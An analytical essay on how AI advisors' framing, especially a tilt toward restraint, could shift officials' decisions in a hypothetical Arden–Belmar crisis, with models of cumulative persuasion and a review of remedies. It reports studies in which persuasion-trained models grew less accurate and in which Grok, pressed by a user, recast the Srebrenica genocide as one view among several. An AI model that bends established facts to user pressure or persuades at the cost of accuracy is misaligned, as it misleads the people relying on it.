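AI seems to persuade mainly through factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to give facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Telling it to use moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values, made it less persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a percentage point. Training models to persuade raised the effect by up to 51 percent, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

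In the 2026 experiments, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and tied with coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

A stability frame that adds no facts would therefore lack the main thing that makes AI persuasive. But an official who asks for a full briefing gets dozens of claims, and a model could select ones that fit its frame. The choice of model may matter too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

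There is less evidence that a model could harden users' views by agreeing with them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. They found that the AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that it could make them more confident.

### Two ways to add up the shifts

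Suppose a week of using a model makes an Arden official one percentage point more likely to choose the hotline over reinforcements. If nothing fades, the total after n weeks is

total shift = n × s

where s is the weekly shift. If the official keeps only a share r of the accumulated shift from one week to the next, the total is

total shift = s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, about 38 percent of a single shift is left after a month, in line with the 2025 follow-up. The table uses this value of r and a weekly shift of one point.

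| Weeks of use | Nothing fades | A fifth fades each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 26 | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| 52 | 52.0 | 5.0 |

After eight weeks, the predicted shift without fading is nearly twice as large as the one with fading, and after a year it is more than ten times as large. With fading, the total can never exceed s / (1 − r), which is 5 points here. If the official stops using the model after eight weeks, the shift a month later would still be 8 points without fading, but only 1.6 with it.

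Adding a fixed shift for each conversation gives impossible totals when effects are large, since eight weekly conversations worth 21 points each would add up to 168 points on a 100-point scale. Steady fading doesn't fit the long follow-up, because a shift that lost a fifth of its size every week would have vanished long before ten months. A compromise is to assume that a tenth of each shift never fades and the rest still loses a fifth every week. That leaves 44 percent of the shift after one month and 10 percent after ten, close to both Hackenburg follow-ups. The total would then be 4.5 points after eight weeks and 9.7 after a year.

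The time between exposures matters as much as their number. If the official moved one point every working day, and the accumulated shift still faded by a fifth per week, it would reach 19 points after eight weeks, compared with 40 if nothing faded. Even 19 is likely too high, because the fortieth version of an argument probably adds less than the first, and people may stop moving once they reach the model's own position. Short gaps between exposures may explain why bias grew quickly over Glickman and Sharot's 300 trials. Research has also found that news frames can reinforce each other when they come close together.

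Velez and colleagues' experiment can't show which account is closer to the truth, because people received its message only about once. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset is better suited to the question, because people discussed one topic with one AI model in each of four weeks. How often people are exposed may also depend on the product. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked models for advice daily for five days, and those with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the others.

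### Many officials, few models

Small shifts can also add up across people. Suppose a group of Arden officials each estimate the chance that Belmar will advance again. Their own errors are typically about 20 percentage points and unrelated to each other, so many of them cancel out when someone averages the estimates. Now suppose they all consult the same model, which adds an error of typically 5 points that is the same for everyone. The typical error of the average is

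√(shared error² + individual error² / number of officials)

| Officials | Without the shared error | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

A single official would hardly notice the difference, but the error in a hundred officials' average would be nearly three times as large. Adding officials doesn't help, because the shared error never cancels. Using several models helps only if their errors differ, but the six models in Solopova and colleagues' crisis simulations all favoured the stability frame to about the same extent.

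*IDEAFix* (2026) found that different models' ideas for solving the same problems were also similar and skewed strongly toward digital technology. Prompts designed to produce more original ideas didn't remove the similarity. The paper cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that AI made individual writers' work more creative but made the work as a whole less varied. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence that models' open-ended answers are alike, so the size of this effect is not settled.

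People may keep using AI in this way even when it harms the group. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) notes that AI ideas attract the average writer, who benefits from them, but the group loses variety it needs. In that study, people wrote alone on short tasks. Colleagues who talk to each other might recover some of the variety, or lose more of it by conforming.

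Groups that mix people and AI seem to do better than AI-only groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks of participants revised each other's stories. The AI-only networks lost diversity, while the mixed networks balanced creativity and diversity better.

These studies measured the variety of stories and product ideas, not of explanations for an adversary's behavior. If the pattern holds for crises, a minister could give too much weight to agreement among officials. Five memos describing Belmar as frightened would be strong evidence if the analysts had reached that view separately, but might provide little more evidence than one memo if all five analysts had started from the same model's briefing.

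## Would a tilt towards stability help or harm, and can it be corrected?

Whether a tilt towards stability helps or harms depends mostly on what the adversary wants. An advisor that calms Arden's officials could prevent a war if Belmar's government is frightened, but could invite the next incursion if Belmar is testing Arden.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist Robert Jervis described both dangers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course memo based on the book, compares them. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another to make it behave better, but the other state becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this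 way, so in this model conciliation is safer than threats.

In the deterrence model, threats are safer than conciliation. If a state makes concessions, the other side concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the first state finally stands firm, the other side doesn't believe it and goes too far. According to notes on adambrown.info, Jervis later used the First World War as the example of a spiral and the Second as the example of failed deterrence.

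The memo also lists conditions that make concessions dangerous: the adversary has aims beyond the ones it declares, its claims are illegitimate, it is strong, or the thing it wants would help it take more. Belmar's post would meet the last condition if it stood on a ridge from which guns could cover the next valley. However, some aggressors sincerely believe they are defending themselves, and conciliation may be safer with them than with aggressors who are probing for weakness.

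Different kinds of spirals may need different treatments. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticizes Jervis for not specifying their elements and distinguishes three types with different causes and solutions. Firmness can fail too. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis points out that deterrence can misfire when the two sides disagree about how much a threat would hurt or how likely it is to be carried out.

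### When the frame changes the decision

Suppose Arden can choose restraint (the hotline and a mutual pullback) or firmness (reinforcements and a deadline). The losses here are invented and combine lives, money and territory.

| Arden's policy | Cost if Belmar is frightened | Cost if Belmar is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 10 | 90 |
| Firmness | 50 | 30 |

If p is the chance that Belmar is expansionist, the expected costs are

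restraint: 10(1 − p) + 90p = 10 + 80p

firmness: 50(1 − p) + 30p = 50 − 20p

The two are equal at p = 0.4. Below 40 percent restraint is cheaper, and above it firmness is.

Now suppose an advisor uses a stability frame, describing Belmar as frightened, and this lowers an official's estimate of p by 15 percentage points. The table compares this advisor with one that always gets the official to choose restraint.

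| Chance that Belmar is expansionist, on the evidence | Expected cost of restraint | Expected cost of firmness | Extra cost of a 15-point tilt | Extra cost of always choosing restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 66 | 36 | 0 | 30 |
| 90% | 82 | 32 | 0 | 50 |

Below the threshold, the frame doesn't change the decision, because an official who reads the evidence correctly would have chosen restraint anyway. The 15-point tilt changes the decision only when p is between 40 and 55 percent, where the two policies lead to nearly equal losses. A moderate tilt therefore does little harm, while a frame that overrides the evidence can do a great deal. Neither improves the decision of an official whose estimate was already right.

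The threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the risk of nuclear war raised the harm from firmness towards a frightened Belmar from 50 to 500, restraint would be better until p reached 89 percent. A strong default towards restraint makes sense in that case, provided that restraint towards an expansionist Belmar doesn't carry a similar risk.

### The case for a calming advisor

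A tilt towards stability can improve decisions if officials tend to overestimate hostility. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in a 2007 article, "Why Hawks Win", that they do. Harvard Magazine quotes their claim that common biases lead national leaders to "exaggerate the evil intentions of adversaries" and to resist necessary concessions. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) expanded the argument to seven biases, three of which fit the valley closely.

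One is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their situation. In the classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers believed. They took the essays as sincere even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. An Arden official making the same error would see forty soldiers crossing a line and attribute it to Belmar's ambitions before considering whether Arden's guns had prompted it.

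Another bias is the illusion of transparency. People overestimate how obvious their own intentions are, so Arden may assume that Belmar knows the artillery is defensive. Kahneman and Renshon cite the American advance towards China's border during the Korean War. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote that the Chinese could have had no evidence of a threat to them. But China had warned that it would intervene, and it did.

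The third is reactive devaluation, which means valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. People could undervalue Belmar's offer of talks for the same reason.

A stability frame could counter all three by describing Belmar's fears and taking its offer seriously. It wouldn't correct other biases on the list, such as overconfidence about winning. To correct that, an official needs a sober estimate of both armies. Simply warning about bias may not be enough, since Kahneman and Renshon report that students who had learned about the attribution error still made it.

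Group discussion doesn't seem to correct hawkish biases. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments and found groups just as prone to these biases as individuals. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. An outside advisor with the opposite leaning might therefore help in a way that group discussion can't. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, used records of 2,881 deliberations between US presidents and their human advisors to argue that advisors' views on force shape what the state does.

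How much calming would be right? Suppose an official overestimates p by an amount h, and the advisor's frame lowers the estimate by t. The remaining error is h − t. If every value of p is equally likely, the average extra cost in the valley example is

50 × (h − t)²

for errors of up to 40 points. The frame therefore helps as long as t is less than twice h. A 10-point hawkish bias costs 0.5 units on average, a 15-point tilt cuts this to about 0.13, and a 30-point tilt raises it to 2. The same 15-point tilt would cost an unbiased colleague 1.1 units.

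Nobody has measured h for officials in a real crisis. Kahneman and Renshon's evidence comes from experiments that didn't involve conflict, and they say they do not present their observation as "a general and exceptionless claim". They also mention Europe in the 1930s, when more politicians should have attributed Hitler's actions to his character. And the advisor may share some of the biases it is supposed to correct. Payne's models, for example, took more risks to avoid a loss.

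In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the researcher Alex de Waal describes asking Claude for a memo to the US president on joining Israel in attacking Iran, based only on material public by 26 February 2026. The memo was cautious, putting the chance of a rapid Iranian collapse at 10 to 15 percent and warning of "severe and in several dimensions irreversible strategic costs".

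This is weak evidence that the model would have corrected a hawkish president. De Waal wrote the prompt after the attack and specifically asked for risks and how Iran would retaliate. The memo was also less dovish than that warning suggests, because its alternatives included covert sabotage and maximum-pressure sanctions.

### What the frame could cost

A tilt towards stability favors whatever already exists, which in a crisis may be only a week old. Once Belmar has built its post, advice to avoid further changes leaves the post in place. People already lean this way in ordinary decisions. Kahneman and Renshon describe Harvard employees who kept their old health plan when new employees, facing the same options, chose differently. The tilt would add to this bias. The best argument for it is that deaths are irreversible, while a government that waits can still act next week. That argument is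 weaker if Belmar uses the week to bring in concrete and artillery.

An appeal to order can also hide an injustice. In Kryshtal's tests, five of the nine model configurations failed in 80 to 100 percent of conversations in which users asked for "balance" about atrocities. One user asked Grok 4 to stop presenting the Srebrenica massacre as genocide at the start of a summary, although international courts have ruled that it was. Grok retitled the summary "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and presented the legal finding as one view among several.

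These rates come from only about 15 conversations per configuration, but the failures are too frequent to be due to chance. Cautious advice doesn't inevitably cause them. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking failed in 7 percent of these conversations, no more than without the pressure. A frame about resolve can also hide injustice, for example if Arden's own guns have been shelling villages.

The frame might also narrow the options people consider. In *AI on the Frontline*, a study by the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organization, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) asked six free chatbots for advice on conflicts in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. They scored the answers on several criteria, including whether each one raised the possibility that negotiation might not be the only or best path. The answers averaged only 2.7 out of 10 on that criterion.

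The questions may explain part of that score. One user was a priest who had already agreed to hold talks with a cartel and wanted to know how to reach agreements with it. The models also scored higher, averaging 5.2, on measures to accompany talks, such as legal incentives and coercive pressure. Their answers covered more than dialogue but rarely addressed whether dialogue was the right starting point.

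The most serious objection is that an adversary could exploit a predictable advisor. Suppose Belmar gains 20 units from another advance if Arden holds back and loses 30 if Arden sends reinforcements. If q is the chance that Arden holds back, the expected gain is

20q − 30(1 − q) = 50q − 30

Belmar gains on average from an advance when q, the chance of restraint, is above 60 percent. If a widely used model raises q from 50 to 70 percent, Belmar's expected result goes from a loss of 5 to a gain of 5. The frame would then cause the kind of incursion that it is badly suited to. The single George Mason wargame, in which China invaded two islands only when it faced GPT-4, is consistent with this.

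Belmar would have to know what Arden's officials read and how far they follow it, which is hard to learn from outside. Predictable restraint also tempts Belmar only if it is expansionist; it would reassure a frightened Belmar, because a government that expects Arden to show restraint has less reason to strike first. The objection is strongest when Arden faces repeated small advances, because Belmar can then learn from each response.

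### Remedies tested on people

None of the following experiments used a stability frame. Most measured whether people answered factual questions correctly, so they show how to limit an AI's influence in general.

The simplest remedy is for officials to write down their own judgement before they consult the model. *Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, describes a reanalysis of ten datasets with 1,229 people. The reanalysis compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI answered separately and then resolved any disagreement. Accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher with the second procedure. The gain was about 8 points for the weakest performers and under 2 for the strongest.

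The module also describes an experiment with 150 people by Agudo and colleagues, which compared people who judged before seeing the AI's advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to get the right answer when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right. In the reanalysis, the separate procedure was worse at filtering out wrong advice but did better overall because the AI was usually right. The two results conflict on what happens when the advice is wrong, which is the case that matters most for a misleading frame.

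Other evidence on order is also mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came first and were negative, and much less after people had read other customers' reviews. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's generally reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three measures of this kind failed among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. That task is closer to judging an adversary than evaluating a product is.

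Time pressure may reverse the benefit of thinking before asking an AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when 393 people could use a language model. Early access helped those who were short of time but hurt those who had enough. An Arden official with a week to prepare should probably think first, but one with twenty minutes may do better to ask straight away.

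Judging first protects the official's own view from the advisor's frame, but if Kahneman and Renshon are right, that view may contain the hawkish bias that the frame would have corrected. The written judgement is still useful because a colleague can compare it with the final memo and see what changed.

Asking for rival frames addresses that problem more directly, because the official has to consider both that Belmar may be frightened and that it may be expansionist. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people had to say why an AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which doing so significantly reduced overreliance, although people found the most effective versions frustrating. Older research with human-written text also found that competing frames weaken each other. The request has to be about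 something the evidence leaves open, such as Belmar's motives. Asking for "both sides" of an established massacre produces the failures that Kryshtal found.

Disclosing a model's leaning can reduce its influence, even when its advice is good. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which argued for the view that most economists hold. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party's sources and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

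| Result | No message | Strongest bias message |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the economists' view, in points on a 0–4 scale | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| People who completely dropped the misconception | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The message cut persuasion by 28 percent. People who read it wrote more and argued more, rather than disengaging. A vaguer message that mentioned bias without giving its direction left people significantly easier to persuade than the partisan messages did. A label on Arden's advisor would therefore need to specify which way the advisor leans.

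A label saying "this model tends to favor restraint" might still work badly. It gives hawks a reason to dismiss the model's advice, while doves may not mind, so it could widen the gap between them. The message in this experiment may have worked, when warnings about biased autocomplete did not, because it set off party loyalty, which the label wouldn't do.

Another remedy is to consult several models. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs. Three advisors improved accuracy over one, but five didn't improve it further. When the advisors agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

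The advisors were simple statistical models, each exactly 70 percent accurate, and the researchers had picked them to be different. If their errors were fully independent, a majority of three would be right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. If they all made the same errors, adding more advisors would leave accuracy at 70 percent. Commercial chatbots are probably somewhere in between. Since these chatbots share the stability frame, an Arden official might get more from one model told to argue that Belmar is expansionist than from four more models with their usual habits.

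### Remedies tested only on models' answers

Changing a model's instructions is the easiest remedy and has produced the largest improvements, but these have been measured only by scoring the models' answers. The scores started low, with an average of 26.7 out of 100 in Bussemaker and Freeman's first test. IFIT staff scored each answer on ten criteria without knowing which model had written it. The models scored close to zero for checking the facts of the conflict or asking what the user wanted. The researchers had considered using language models as judges but found them too generous.

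IFIT then put a paragraph of guidance before the question, telling the models, among other things, to ask clarifying questions, disclose risks, acknowledge trade-offs and consider whether something other than negotiation might work better. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. A year later, IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) gave new scores for the same six products on the original three scenarios.

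| Model | 2025 | 2025 with the added paragraph | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 59.7 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | under 50 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 50.3 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | under 50 | 30.6 |
| Grok | 32.1 | under 50 | 41.5 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | under 50 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | about 44 | 37.1 |

One paragraph improved the average more than a year of new models did, but most of that gain came from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The other four models improved by only about 10 points on average.

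The comparison also slightly overstates the paragraph's effect. The second test used only the Mexican and Syrian scenarios, according to IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025). The models had averaged 28.4 on those two in the first test, so the gain on the same scenarios is closer to 16 points.

A bigger problem is that IFIT based the paragraph on its own scoring criteria. A model given those criteria should score higher whether or not its advice is wiser. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from three criteria: checking the context, checking the user's goals and disclosing risks. These habits are useful, especially to a priest about to meet a cartel. But the three criteria don't measure whether the model changed its frame, and a longer list of risks could even strengthen a stability frame.

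Other instructions have changed models' choices. For example, writing about de-escalation made Mistral-7B escalate less. An instruction could presumably also reduce a model's tilt towards restraint. In the valley case, a ministry could tell its advisor to give the evidence on each condition in the MIT memo, estimate the chance that Belmar is expansionist, and say what Belmar would probably do next if that estimate were wrong. The choice between restraint and firmness depends on that chance. The instruction would also need to be tested on officials, who might read the estimate and skip the evidence.
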